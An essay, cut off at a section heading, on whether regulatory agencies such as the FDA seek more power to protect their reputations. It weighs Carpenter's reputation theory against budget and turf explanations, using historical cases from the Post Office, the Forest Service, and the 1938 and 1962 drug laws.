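# Do Regulators Expand to Protect Their Reputations? The FDA, Other Agencies and the Case of AI Safety

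## How reputation could lead an agency to seek more power

A regulatory agency is a government body that makes and enforces detailed rules for an industry or activity, using powers given to it by a legislature. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. An agency's remit, which lawyers call its jurisdiction, is the set of products, firms and activities over which it has legal authority. Remits change over time. Some agencies have ended up regulating things that no legislator had in mind when the agency began, others have lost responsibilities to rival agencies, and at least one spent three years asking Congress to remove one of its responsibilities.

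Political scientists and economists have several explanations for why agencies seek more power, and one is that agencies want to protect their reputations. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard University, developed this explanation in two books, the first on American government departments before 1930 and the second on the FDA. Roughly, he argues that politicians defer to an agency known for expertise and vigilance, so officials who see that reputation under threat may seek new authority to protect it. The question is more pressing now that governments are setting up bodies to oversee advanced artificial intelligence. If Carpenter is right, what such a body does after a public failure will depend a good deal on who is watching and whom they blame.

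### Reputation, audiences and autonomy

Carpenter defines reputation broadly, as "any set of beliefs that an audience holds about an individual or organization" (*Science and Politics at the FDA*, interview in Pharmaceutical Executive, 2010). An audience is a group whose opinion of the agency affects its power, such as legislators, judges, scientists, regulated firms, patients or the press. Audiences differ, so one agency can have several reputations at once. A 2007 draft introduction to *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's book on the FDA, describes a warm image of the agency as the protector of patients and a fiercer one that its officials project to drug companies and doctors.

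An agency's reputation is what outside groups believe about its distinctive abilities, role and duties. Maor (2016), in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework*, stresses that the beliefs that matter are about what only that agency can do. If politicians can get the same service elsewhere, they have little reason to put up with officials whose policies they dislike.

A reputation of this sort gives an agency bureaucratic autonomy. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, says officials have autonomy when they act as they wish and politicians and organized interests defer to them, even though those groups would have preferred a different action or none. By this definition, an agency that carries out a policy Congress likes anyway is obedient rather than autonomous. Other scholars use the term differently, for instance for any failure to do what politicians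 want, and Caughey et al., in a working paper on the concept, endorse an earlier complaint about this confusion. Carpenter's sense is narrower and easier to look for, since it requires evidence of what politicians would have preferred.

Carpenter compared the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture with the much weaker Interior Department. He concluded that to be autonomous, an agency needs a unique reputation, the competence to back it up, and supporters from more than one party, class or interest group.

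One reason an agency may want more authority is that its power and reputation reinforce each other. "Power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power," Carpenter writes of the FDA. The agency has gatekeeping power, meaning that it can keep a product off the market until it approves it. Public trust helps the agency keep this power, and each time it uses the power to avert a harm, the public has another reason to trust it. But in his praise for *Reputation and Power* on Princeton University Press's page for the book, the political scientist Richard Bensel remarks that reputation gave the FDA autonomy and then took it away through ever-rising expectations of performance. People who have learned to rely on an agency may blame it even for harms that it had no legal power to prevent. Officials can respond by explaining the limits of their authority or by trying to extend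 it.

### The four sides of a reputation

Carpenter divides an agency's reputation into four sides, which Rimkutė's research review *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (2022) sets out. One is performance, which is whether the agency achieves its purpose, and with enough vigour. The FDA's reputation for performance was helped greatly by Frances Kelsey, an FDA officer who refused to let the drug thalidomide onto the US market. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter calls her refusal the most vivid event in building the agency's reputation.

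The moral side of an agency's reputation concerns whether the agency protects people, shows compassion to those its decisions hurt, and stays free of improper influence. User fees, which drug companies pay towards the review of their own products, have hurt the FDA's moral reputation. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the fees had added to the perception that the agency was in the industry's pocket.

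Technical reputation is about whether the agency has the knowledge and methods to get things right. During the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, Rimkutė recounts, the director of the European Food Safety Authority publicly described the accusations against his agency as an orchestrated campaign to discredit its science. He defended the agency's methods rather than appealing to compassion or results.

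The last element is procedure, meaning whether officials reached a decision by the steps that law and accepted practice require. Lester Crawford, an FDA commissioner, overruled a decision to let Americans buy the morning-after pill Plan B without a prescription, against the data and the consensus of the agency's staff. Carpenter condemned this. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about 15 years and disagrees with Carpenter about a good deal, agrees with him on this point in *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's FDA book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

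An agency cannot always improve all four sides of its reputation at once. When FDA officials disagreed about the diabetes drug Avandia, the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, posted their conflicting memos on the agency's website. Carpenter saw the value of this openness, but also saw that it might give readers the impression of massive infighting.

Criticism of an agency's performance is probably the kind most likely to lead it to seek more power. Officials can answer doubts about their science by publishing more data, and doubts about procedure by holding more hearings. A charge that the agency failed to protect people is harder to answer without taking action, and sometimes the agency lacks the power to act. This is an inference, though. Rimkutė reports that agencies respond most strongly to attacks on their weak points, but she also says that researchers still know little about which aspect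 of their reputation agencies put first, or exactly how a threat changes what they do.

### Five ways to gain power

Carpenter distinguishes gatekeeping power from directive power (ordering a company to do something, such as open its factory to inspectors) and conceptual power (defining the terms and methods an industry works with). The ways an agency can gain more power differ mainly in whose agreement its officials need before they start.

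| Way of expanding | What happens | Whose agreement officials need first | Example from the FDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New statute | The legislature adds an authority | Congress and, normally, the president | Power to require further trials of a drug after approval |
| Jurisdictional claim | The agency announces that existing law already covers something it has not regulated before | Usually no legislator's, though a court may reject the claim later | Claims over cigarettes and over tests that laboratories make for their own use |
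| Stricter use of existing powers | Officials demand more under the same law | Usually nobody's, until someone sues | Asking that a new drug beat existing treatments |
| More staff or money | The agency can do more of what it already may do | Whoever votes the budget or sets the fees | Large budget increases in the 2000s |
| Conceptual power | Firms and scientists adopt the agency's terms and methods | That of the people who adopt them | The three phases of clinical trials |

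Jurisdictional claims are the most interesting of these for a theory about officials' motives, because officials can make them on their own initiative. Maor has studied how agencies construct their own jurisdictions in this way. An agency's conceptual power can reach well beyond its own country. In Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter gives the examples of the three phases of clinical trials and the system for judging bioequivalence (whether two versions of a drug act alike in the body). FDA officials established both, and others have copied them throughout the world.

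Keeping the five apart also helps explain a dispute between Carpenter and Miller. Carpenter thought in 2010 that the FDA's power had been shrinking for years, because the rise of conservative politics and of a global drug industry had made people take the agency's word less seriously. Miller, in Issues in Science and Technology, found this puzzling, because over the same period he saw new statutes, rapidly growing budgets and demands on drug companies that he thought sometimes went beyond the law. An agency can gain legal authority and money while its standing with the people it regulates declines, so both men may have been describing real changes.

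### Budgets and turf

At least two other motives are serious alternatives to reputation. William Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, proposed that officials maximize their bureau's total budget. He argued that salary, patronage, power and public reputation all rise with the budget, so even an official who doesn't care about money will want a larger budget to get things done. His model therefore treats reputation as a result of having a large budget.

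He also argued that a bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject, instead of selling its services by the unit. The bureau can therefore use the high value of its first units of output to pay for later ones that cost more than they are worth. If one more unit is worth *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is output, the legislature would pay at most *aQ* − *bQ*²/2 for everything. If total cost is *cQ* + *dQ*², the bureau grows until the budget only just covers the cost, at *Q* = 2(*a* − *c*)/(*b* + 2*d*), or until further output has no value, at *Q* = *a*/*b*, whichever comes first. In Niskanen's example, *a* is 200, *b* is 1, *c* is 75 and *d* is 0.25. A competitive industry would produce 100 units, and the bureau produces about 167. The bureau's last unit is worth about 33 and costs about 158, so the bureau is too big even if it wastes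 nothing.

A budget-maximizing bureau would take on any new task that came with enough money, and it would campaign for more in quiet years as well as after scandals. It would accept work that hurt its reputation if its budget grew enough, but would have little interest in claiming jurisdiction that brought lawsuits and no funds. Carpenter's account gives no reason to expect any of this behavior.

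In his 1975 essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, James Q. Wilson complained that theories of this type ignore what agencies do, the constitution they work under, and what citizens and legislators want. His best counterexample was the military. After the Second World War the US Army shrank from over eight million men to half a million, and for about 170 years politicians alone had decided how large the armed forces should be. This is strong evidence against the idea that bureaucracies grow by themselves. It is weaker evidence about what officials want, since in Niskanen's model, too, a bureau shrinks when the legislature wants less of what it supplies, even if its officials would rather keep it large.

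Wilson argued that agency heads care about autonomy, meaning a clear job and freedom from rivals and outside interference. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarizes his view that executives guard turf, seek to preserve the agency's independence, build political support and struggle for resources. An agency that guards its turf may well turn down new responsibilities if they would bring controversy or make its mission less clear. Wilson's standard example was the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover. Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, a review of Wilson's 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, lists the bureau as a reluctant participant in the drug war, and Kirkus Reviews' *The Investigators*, on one of his earlier books, mentions Hoover's wish to keep agents away from temptation. A reader's summary of *Bureaucracy* on Goodreads adds that the Army worked in 1947 to create a separate air force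 and that Social Security officials tried to avoid taking on disability payments.

The FBI case fits Carpenter's account as well as Wilson's, because staying out of drug enforcement protected the bureau from a corruption scandal that would have ruined its reputation. The Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles is a better example for distinguishing the two accounts. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, a chapter of the 1989 book, Wilson describes how the Registry could plausibly have let people also pay taxes and parking fines at its offices. Citizens complained about the Registry more than about any other state agency, and a more useful office might have improved its reputation, but it seemed content to provide one service. Wilson would expect an agency to pass up a popular and fairly safe new task, whereas Carpenter's account does not lead one to expect it. The case is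 limited evidence, however, because the Registry was also badly short of staff, having lost about a quarter of its workforce in 1981.

Concerns about turf and reputation may also work together. Busuioc's *Friend or Foe?* combines the two to explain why national authorities cooperated smoothly with Frontex, the European Union's border agency, while cooperation with Europol, its police agency, set off strong efforts to protect turf. If she is right, officials defend their turf most strongly when their reputation depends on the work it covers.

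### Two illustrations with invented numbers

The reputation account is easier to assess with some arithmetic. All the figures below are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

In a simple example of regulatory caution, approving a harmful product does society 100 units of harm, approving a useful one brings 20 units of benefit, and refusing either has no effect. If *p* is the chance that the product is harmful, approval benefits society on average when 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 100*p*, which means *p* is below 16.7%.

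Now suppose that the public blames the agency for all the harm but gives it credit for only a tenth of the benefit. Its officials compare 2(1 − *p*) with 100*p*, and they stop approving products when the chance of harm exceeds about 2%. They will reject a product with a 10% chance of harm, even though society would gain 8 from it on average. Miller describes this asymmetry from the inside in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He says a bad approval brings congressional hearings and can end a career, whereas keeping a good drug from patients is usually a "nonevent".

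The threshold depends on who is paying attention, so concern for reputation does not always make officials stricter. If organized patients made the agency feel half of the benefit, it would keep approving up to about 9%. This is one reason Carpenter rejects the picture of an agency that always obstructs, and he points to the FDA's flexibility on HIV and cancer drugs.

In the second illustration, an agency is deciding whether to take charge of a neighboring field that nobody regulates, where there is a 10% chance of a serious harm. If the agency stays out and the harm occurs, it suffers blame of 30, so its expected loss is 3. If it takes charge, its oversight cuts the chance of harm to 5%, but the blame rises to 100 because the public now holds it fully responsible. The expected loss from blame is then 5, and the legal fight over its authority adds 1, for a total of 6. The agency therefore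 stays out, even though taking charge would halve the chance of harm.

After a scandal, the danger may be no greater than before, but people have begun to ask where the regulator was, and the blame it would face for the next harm as a bystander rises from 30 to 80. Staying out now means a loss of 8, while taking charge still means a loss of 6, so the agency takes charge. It switches only when bystander blame passes 60, so a milder scare, perhaps a near-miss (a harm that people narrowly avoided, or that struck somewhere else), might raise the figure to 50 without changing its decision.

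The example can also include the rival motives. If taking charge brings a larger budget that officials value at 4, the net loss from doing so falls from 6 to 2, and the agency takes charge even before a scandal, as Niskanen would expect. If taking charge instead disrupts the agency's settled mission, adding a loss of 3, the total rises to 9, and the agency stays out even after the scandal, as Wilson would expect.

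An agency's competence also matters. If oversight could reduce the chance of harm only to 8%, taking charge would again mean a loss of 9. Carpenter made a similar point when he told Pharmaceutical Executive that the power-hungry FDA is a myth and that its officials usually want authority when they think they can use it for public health. By contrast, in 1920 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads, to draw up a national plan for merging them. According to Carpenter, the commission was so badly organized for planning that in each year from 1926 to 1928 it asked Congress to take the task away.

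### What would count against the account

The account may be able to explain almost anything an agency does. Every agency has many audiences, and at least one of them is usually unhappy, so a scholar who knows what the agency did can nearly always find a threat that would have prompted it. Carpenter's advice, which Rimkutė quotes, is to "look at the audience, and look at the threats". This tests the account only if the scholar identifies which audience could hurt the agency, and which aspect of its reputation is vulnerable, before checking what officials did.

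Timing is the simplest check. If agencies claim new fields as often in calm years as after scandals, or if their claims track available funding, Niskanen's motive explains their expansion better than reputation does. A capable agency that stayed out of a new field despite rising blame and an easy legal route into it would be evidence for Wilson's view.

Legislators also have their own reputations to protect, and after a disaster they may give an agency powers it never sought in order to avoid blame. A new statute is therefore weak evidence about the agency's motives unless its officials asked for the authority or helped write the bill.

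Officials may instead want more power to prevent harm, which is harder to rule out because the behaviour would often look the same. The difference would show when one harm is visible and another of the same size is hidden. Officials acting from duty would pursue both about equally hard, while officials protecting a reputation would focus on the visible one.

In Carpenter's account, a threatened reputation makes an agency want more power, and a good reputation persuades politicians to grant it. A visible failure should therefore make an agency want more power but leave it less able to get it. If disgraced agencies gain authority as readily as admired ones, something other than reputation explains the gains. And if politicians can take away a well-regarded agency's independence with little political damage to themselves, reputation protects agencies less than Carpenter supposes.

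## The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, 1862–1928

Around 1890 the United States Post Office was an unlikely place to find independent officials, because it had more patronage jobs, which politicians gave to party supporters, than all other federal departments combined. According to *Rural Free Delivery* (Wells 2025), about 77,000 of these jobs belonged to fourth-class postmasters, who typically ran a village post office from their own general store and kept the local congressman informed about his district. Yet by 1913 postal officials had closed nearly 20,000 of these offices, brought the mail to millions of rural homes, opened savings banks and entered the parcel business.

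The Department of Agriculture, one of the smallest in the government, meanwhile took over the national forests and the regulation of food and medicines. The Interior Department managed vast public lands and paid out billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, but it lost the forests to Agriculture. Its officials squandered the money for irrigating the West, and Congress put their projects under outside review.

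Carpenter built his theory on this contrast. All three departments were at least a generation old by 1900 and kept their names and main functions throughout the period. Interior had money to give to people of every class in every state, so neither a large budget nor grateful beneficiaries can be enough to make officials independent. Agriculture was the government's leading scientific department, but the Post Office became independent with hardly any scientists, so scientific expertise can't be necessary.

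His own explanation has three conditions. An agency needs distinctive competence and varied support, both of which Interior lacked. Its officials must also want something that politicians and interest groups do not, since otherwise they have no occasion to act independently. Interior's pension officials had one main network of supporters, made up of congressional Republicans and the Union veterans' organization, and did what those supporters wanted.

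### Mail for farmers

In 1890 only about 19 million of nearly 62 million Americans had mail delivered to their doors, according to Fuller's *Rural Free Delivery In Hardin County*. Everyone else had to collect it, which could take a farmer most of a day. Rural free delivery, the programme that ended these trips, is Carpenter's main example from the Post Office.

The officials who built farm delivery had aims of their own. They came chiefly from the Railway Mail Service, a close-knit branch of the department whose members thought most postmasters inefficient and politically protected (Carpenter 1999, *From Patronage to Policy*). Farm delivery would help farmers, but it would also make many village postmasters unnecessary. In 1901 August Machen, who ran the programme, obtained a regulation requiring the department to close at least one fourth-class post office in each community that got a new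 route.

At first these officials could not show they were competent to run anything new. John Wanamaker, a department-store owner who became postmaster general in 1889, proposed rural delivery, a parcel post and a government telegraph. The department's deficit was then over 10% of its revenue, and Congress balked. Over the following years officials sent more and more inspectors into local offices to standardize accounts, working hours and deliveries. The inspection force tripled between 1897 and 1910, to more than 300, while the deficit fell from 13.1% of revenue to 2.3%. In 36 of Iowa's larger post offices, each one-point increase in the percentage of inspectors who had trained in the Railway Mail Service was associated with savings of about $93 a year per office.

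Carpenter grants that these figures cannot prove the inspectors caused the savings. Aneja and Xu provide some independent support in *Strengthening State Capacity*. Using records from over 2,700 cities, they found that post offices under civil service rules made fewer delivery errors and had lower unit costs. Part of the credit therefore belongs to Congress, which passed the civil service law in 1883.

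Small trials also helped. Congress gave $10,000 for an experiment in 1891, and revenue rose at 40 of the 46 participating offices. In 1899 Machen tried the system across Carroll County, Maryland, where he replaced 63 of the 94 post offices and 33 private mail contracts with four postal wagons and 26 carriers. Wells reports that the county's postal revenue rose 23% and that the trial cost only $236 net. These results were too encouraging, since rural delivery nationally cost more than it brought in, but by then Congress had already made the service permanent in 1902.

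Several groups supported the programme. Wanamaker courted the National Grange, a leading farmers' organization, as well as business and civic leaders, and he published essays urging farmers to petition Congress. From 1898 Machen required a petition signed by 150 families for every new route, so a congressman who opposed rural delivery was refusing a request from named constituents.

The Post Office then won postal savings in 1910, over the opposition of the bankers' associations, and parcel post in 1912, over that of the retailers. Its old reputation for sloth had given reformers a reason to want new programmes and Congress a reason to refuse them. Postal savings and parcel post passed only after its finances had improved.

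### Did officials move first?

Farmers wanted rural delivery whoever ran the Post Office, so perhaps officials only supplied what voters demanded. The Grange had made rural delivery a national goal in the 1870s, well before Wanamaker took office. According to a history on the Postal Regulatory Commission's website, the Populists, a coalition of rural interests, and the Progressives tested the boundaries of postal enterprise more vigorously between 1880 and 1920 than anyone did at any other time. Britain, France and Canada started rural delivery at about the same time or earlier, which suggests that Americans would eventually have got it without Wanamaker or Machen.

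Carpenter claims that officials took the lead. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) summarizes his view that mid-level bureau chiefs thought of programmes such as the parcel post and the agricultural extension service, and often succeeded despite an indifferent or hostile Congress. For rural delivery, his evidence is mostly about timing. In *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a reply to the political scientist Samuel Kernell, he points out that Wanamaker's appeal in 1891 set off farmers' petitions, that their volume rose and fell through the decade, and that they multiplied after Machen called for them in 1898. This is decent evidence that officials organized the demand, but it does not show that they created it, because a call for petitions works only if people already want the service.

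The mid-1890s fit Carpenter's argument poorly. Wilson Bissell, who became postmaster general in 1893, refused to run the experiment, and Congress raised the funding from $10,000 to $20,000 and then $40,000 before his successor reluctantly went ahead. Carpenter answers that Bissell thought the original sum too small to be worth spending, given that Wanamaker had asked for $6 million, and that lower-level officials kept the idea alive. Even so, the head of the department resisted pressure from Congress for about three years.

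Party politics can explain a good deal too. In *Congress and America's Political Development*, Kernell and McDonald (1999) found that first-term Republicans who faced difficult campaigns in 1900 got the most early routes, and Democrats in the same position got the fewest. Carpenter accepts this pattern, but adds that officials also favoured districts with high literacy, where people used the mail more, and that these districts tended to vote Republican anyway. If officials handed out routes much as Republican leaders would have done, Congress may simply have delegated the job to people it trusted.

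An agency is autonomous in Carpenter's sense only if politicians would have preferred something other than what it did. The closing of village post offices is a better test of this, because the postmasters were old allies of the congressmen and fought hard to stay open. In a sample of 132 fourth-class offices in one Iowa district, 49 had closed by 1908, and after 1901 the offices whose postmasters had served longest closed soonest. Kernell suspects that congressmen were glad to let officials close the offices and take the blame. The public record would look much the same whether congressmen opposed the closings or welcomed them, since in both cases they would keep quiet while the department acted.

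The letters of Gilbert Haugen, the district's congressman, are also mixed evidence of the department's independence. Officials turned down routes he had recommended, and Machen warned him that one route would have to be dropped unless somebody found a suitable carrier. But one of the department's inspectors chose "strong" Republicans as carriers and campaigned for Haugen on his rounds. Another part of the Post Office, which had enforced laws against pornography since the 1870s, gave a clearer sign of independence. After 1905, President Theodore Roosevelt and congressional Republicans tried to use these enforcement powers against their political opponents, and postal officials refused.

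### Pinchot and the forests

The campaign for the national forests is better evidence for Carpenter, because the politicians' objections are on record. Gifford Pinchot was chief forester at the Department of Agriculture, but the forests belonged to Interior. He wanted to charge people for using them and to restrict grazing. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, a powerful Republican in the House of Representatives, denounced the proposal to transfer the forests to Agriculture and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Congress approved the transfer in 1905, even though Cannon was by then Speaker. Committee members who had applauded his speech helped it pass.

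Pinchot had persuaded much of the press that only his bureau understood forestry. The Interior Department made this easier. American Affairs' *Personnel Is Policy* quotes his later complaint that the department's General Land Office had done no research and that its mishandling of public land had become a scandal. Pinchot was hardly a neutral witness. He also worked hard to publicize his own bureau's achievements, and the Forest Service eventually mailed more than nine million circulars a year.

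Pinchot's supporters included the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Audubon Society, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organizations and the National Board of Trade. They had little in common besides their support for him, which made them hard to resist. A party leader can offer a single lobby some other favour, or ignore it if its members vote for the other side. Cannon could do neither with a coalition of conservationists, businessmen and some of the ranchers who would be paying the fees. Most congressmen of either party probably had some of these people in their districts. Refusing Pinchot meant disappointing several of these groups at once, and no other agency could offer them the same expertise.

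Once he controlled the forests, Pinchot imposed fees on loggers, miners and ranchers that the 1905 act had not provided for. Cannon's allies protested that he was making law, but Congress mostly stood by. This closely fits Carpenter's definition of autonomy, but it may not be typical. American Affairs argues that agencies of this period occasionally won fights with politicians but mostly had no need to fight, because politicians valued their work.

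Three departments are also a small sample, and Carpenter knew how each story ended before he began. He collected more than 50,000 pages of original documents, but hindsight is still a problem. Interior's poor reputation was part of the reason it lost the forests, but historians' low opinion of the department is itself partly a result of that loss.

He does have more than three cases to compare, because each department contained several bureaus and because the Post Office failed to win programmes in the early 1890s that it won later. But the bureaus shared leaders and allies, and the political climate changed between the early failures and the later successes. A fairer test would rate the reputations of many bureaus from the newspapers and hearings of, say, 1900, and then see which gained authority over the next ten years.

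### Wiley and the 1906 Act

Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist, built an even larger coalition than Pinchot's. He campaigned for twenty years for a national law on food and drugs, and Republican Congresses voted his bill down in the late 1890s and early 1900s. In 1902 he obtained federal money to study how preservatives such as formaldehyde affected people who ate them. The experiment could disturb even people who knew no chemistry, and its subjects, volunteers who worked at the department, became famous as the "poison squad".

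Javorsky writes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that Wiley concluded manufacturers should have to prove their products safe and labels should tell people what they were consuming. He took this message to women's clubs, consumer groups and journalists, and by 1905 "Dr. Wiley" was a household name. More than a hundred organizations backed his bill. They included the American Medical Association, the Grange, the Women's Christian Temperance Union and the National Board of Trade, and they needed to agree only that the bill should pass.

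Wiley and his colleagues wrote the 1906 Food and Drugs Act themselves, which Carpenter regards as a decisive break with nineteenth-century practice. Cannon opposed them and lost again. Afterwards, the same groups defended Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry whenever opponents tried to restrict what the department could do.

Public anger probably helped too. Early in 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused a scandal about Chicago's meatpackers. Wiley had already been campaigning for two decades, but the scandal may explain why Congress gave way that year. It did not harm his bureau, which had had no power to stop the meatpackers and so was not to blame. Like Pinchot, he asked for more authority when his reputation was strong, so neither man's success can show that officials seek power to repair a damaged reputation.

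The Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA, enforced the new law. Its powers were modest at first because the act dealt largely with labels. Companies could sell new medicines without permission until Congress passed a stronger law in 1938. In 1916 the bureau tested Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment, which had been on sale since at least the 1890s, and found it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley did not contest the charges and paid a $20 fine.

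## How the FDA gained control over new drugs, 1937–1966

In the mid-1930s a company could legally sell a poisonous medicine if the label was accurate, and the FDA could usually act only after people had started taking it. By 1966 a company had to notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people and get the agency's permission before selling it.

Congress gave the FDA most of its control over new drugs through two laws, passed in 1938 and 1962, each after a drug disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article by Carpenter and Gisela Sin, describes the usual explanation as a "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond by regulating. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that this explanation leaves out the most important people. According to a former FDA employee's review of the book in Asterisk, he mainly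 credits the agency and its allies in Congress, who influenced how the public understood each crisis.

### The bill of 1933

In early 1933 Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, visited Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture, to explain a letter about insecticide on fruit. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, recounts that Campbell also described other faults of the 1906 act and left with permission to draft a replacement. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers, a law professor who served in the drafting group, gives Tugwell more of the credit for starting the campaign for a new law but confirms that the ideas in the bill came mainly from the FDA.

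The agency could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it put on an exhibition of labels, advertisements and pictures of products that it could stop only with great difficulty or not at all. One was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that could kill a diabetic who took it instead of insulin. A jury had acquitted its maker. The exhibition became known as the "American Chamber of Horrors", and Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter whom the FDA had hired to educate the public, wrote a book with the same title. The book helped win the support of many women's organizations.

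The stronger opponents included the makers of patent medicines, publishers who feared for their advertising income, and apple growers who wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on insecticide. The Federal Trade Commission, which already regulated advertising, did not want to share that job with the FDA. Sam Rayburn, a Democratic leader in the House, said in 1936 that the commission's members had lobbied as hard as anyone he had seen on any bill in his 23 years there. The House sided with the commission by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died for that session. Two years later the commission also opposed an amendment that would have given it heavier penalties for false advertising. This is good evidence for Wilson's view of agencies, because the commission fought to keep its territory and then opposed stronger powers within it.

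Few voters heard about any of this. Cavers found that in five years the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He thought some law was likely to pass at nearly every point, and that the real fight was over how strong it would be.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections. Patients took it as tablets or powder, but a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company checked the mixture's flavour, smell and appearance. Ballentine (1981) notes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but the law did not require any. Massengill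 shipped 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide in September 1937. People drank about six gallons, and more than 100 died, including many children.

The FDA heard about the deaths on October 14 and put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to work finding the rest of the drug. They went through thousands of order slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom gave his information only after Texas authorities jailed him. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that none of his patients had died. The inspector then found a bottle with the doctor's label on a fresh grave, where the dead man's family had left it according to custom, and learned that four of the doctor's patients had died. Inspectors and local officials recovered over 234 gallons of the drug.

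The FDA could seize the medicine only because its label was false. The word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the company would have broken no federal law. It paid a fine of $26,000, the largest ever under the 1906 act.

Campbell used the disaster to argue for new legislation. He called the charge against Massengill "technical and trivial" and reminded the public that another new drug, dinitrophenol, was still causing deaths and blindness. The political scientist Keith Whittington describes the publicity campaign in *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, his review of Carpenter's book for the Reason Foundation. FDA officials took reporters with them as they flew around the country seizing bottles. The press had at first played the story down as one about Black southerners taking a remedy for venereal disease, though the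 victims were in fact of many kinds. The coverage changed after Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died. Officials then called for a "governmental licensing system" for new drugs.

### What the 1938 act added

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. It required the maker of a new drug to send the government the drug's safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Officials had 60 days, which they could extend to 180, to refuse the application on grounds such as inadequate testing. If they did nothing, the company could start selling the drug, so the FDA's new gatekeeping power was limited.

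Asterisk's review says that the agency had been seeking the power to approve drugs for some time before the disaster. But Cavers, who helped write the original bill, recalled that the 1933 drafting group left out licensing, partly because it would never have passed and partly because he and others doubted that the science was ready. He considered the elixir "directly responsible" for the section on new drugs. He is the better witness on the original bill, but officials may have changed their minds before the deaths. AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* reports that the FDA surveyed sulfanilamide manufacturers in the summer of 1937, and that someone then drafted an outline for regulating the drug.

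The deaths were an overwhelming argument for giving the FDA power over the safety of new drugs, but they did not win it control of drug advertising. In March 1938, about five months after the recall, Congress settled that dispute in the Federal Trade Commission's favour. The apple growers then persuaded the House to let district courts delay the department's regulations. Wallace said he would rather keep the 1906 act than accept this provision, and a conference of the two chambers softened it.

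Allies may also have helped with the final push. Lamb's papers mention a rumour that Shirley Temple, then a child star, might play one of the elixir's victims in a film. Lamb suspected that somebody had made up the rumour to pressure the Senate, where one opponent apparently complained bitterly about the film. Junod tells the story without vouching for it.

Over the next twenty years, officials interpreted the act more broadly than Congress had written it. Reviewers started comparing a drug's benefits with its risks, because toxicity that may be acceptable in a cancer drug is not acceptable in a cold remedy. Whittington notes that this led them to ask whether a drug worked better than a placebo or an existing drug. Critics objected that Congress had told the agency to judge safety and had left effectiveness to doctors.

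### Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Supervisors at the FDA thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review, so they gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

Kelsey described the thalidomide review in an oral history for the FDA. A drug was approved automatically unless reviewers wrote to the company within 60 days to explain why its application was incomplete. Kelsey found problems with thalidomide, as did a chemist and a pharmacologist. Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports on its use in patients, but many were more like testimonials than studies. For over a year, the company submitted more material and the reviewers found more deficiencies.

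Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She reasoned that a drug that could do this to an adult within months might also harm a fetus, which could be exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label and kept pressing for a decision, since Christmas was the best season for selling sedatives. On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey was surprised. She had objected that nobody had shown the drug to be safe, but she had not specifically had missing arms and legs in mind.

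According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. The United States largely avoided this harm. The FDA knew of about 17 cases there, and in roughly half of those cases the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

Kelsey's refusal was not simply luck, since other FDA officials were just as rigorous and stubborn in Carpenter's view, according to a review of his book in Jotwell. But the agency had missed how widely Merrell was giving thalidomide to doctors across the country as an "experimental" drug. The company told some of them that it would soon be on sale and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA knew of only thirty or forty of these doctors until it demanded a full list in April 1962. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* put the number at 1,231. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental, and Scientific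 American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* says that thousands of Americans were still taking it in July, unaware of the danger.

A hostile senator could have used these facts to attack the FDA. A company had handed out an unapproved drug on a huge scale without the agency noticing, and the full list of doctors had arrived nearly five months after the news from Germany.

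### The leak and the 1962 amendments

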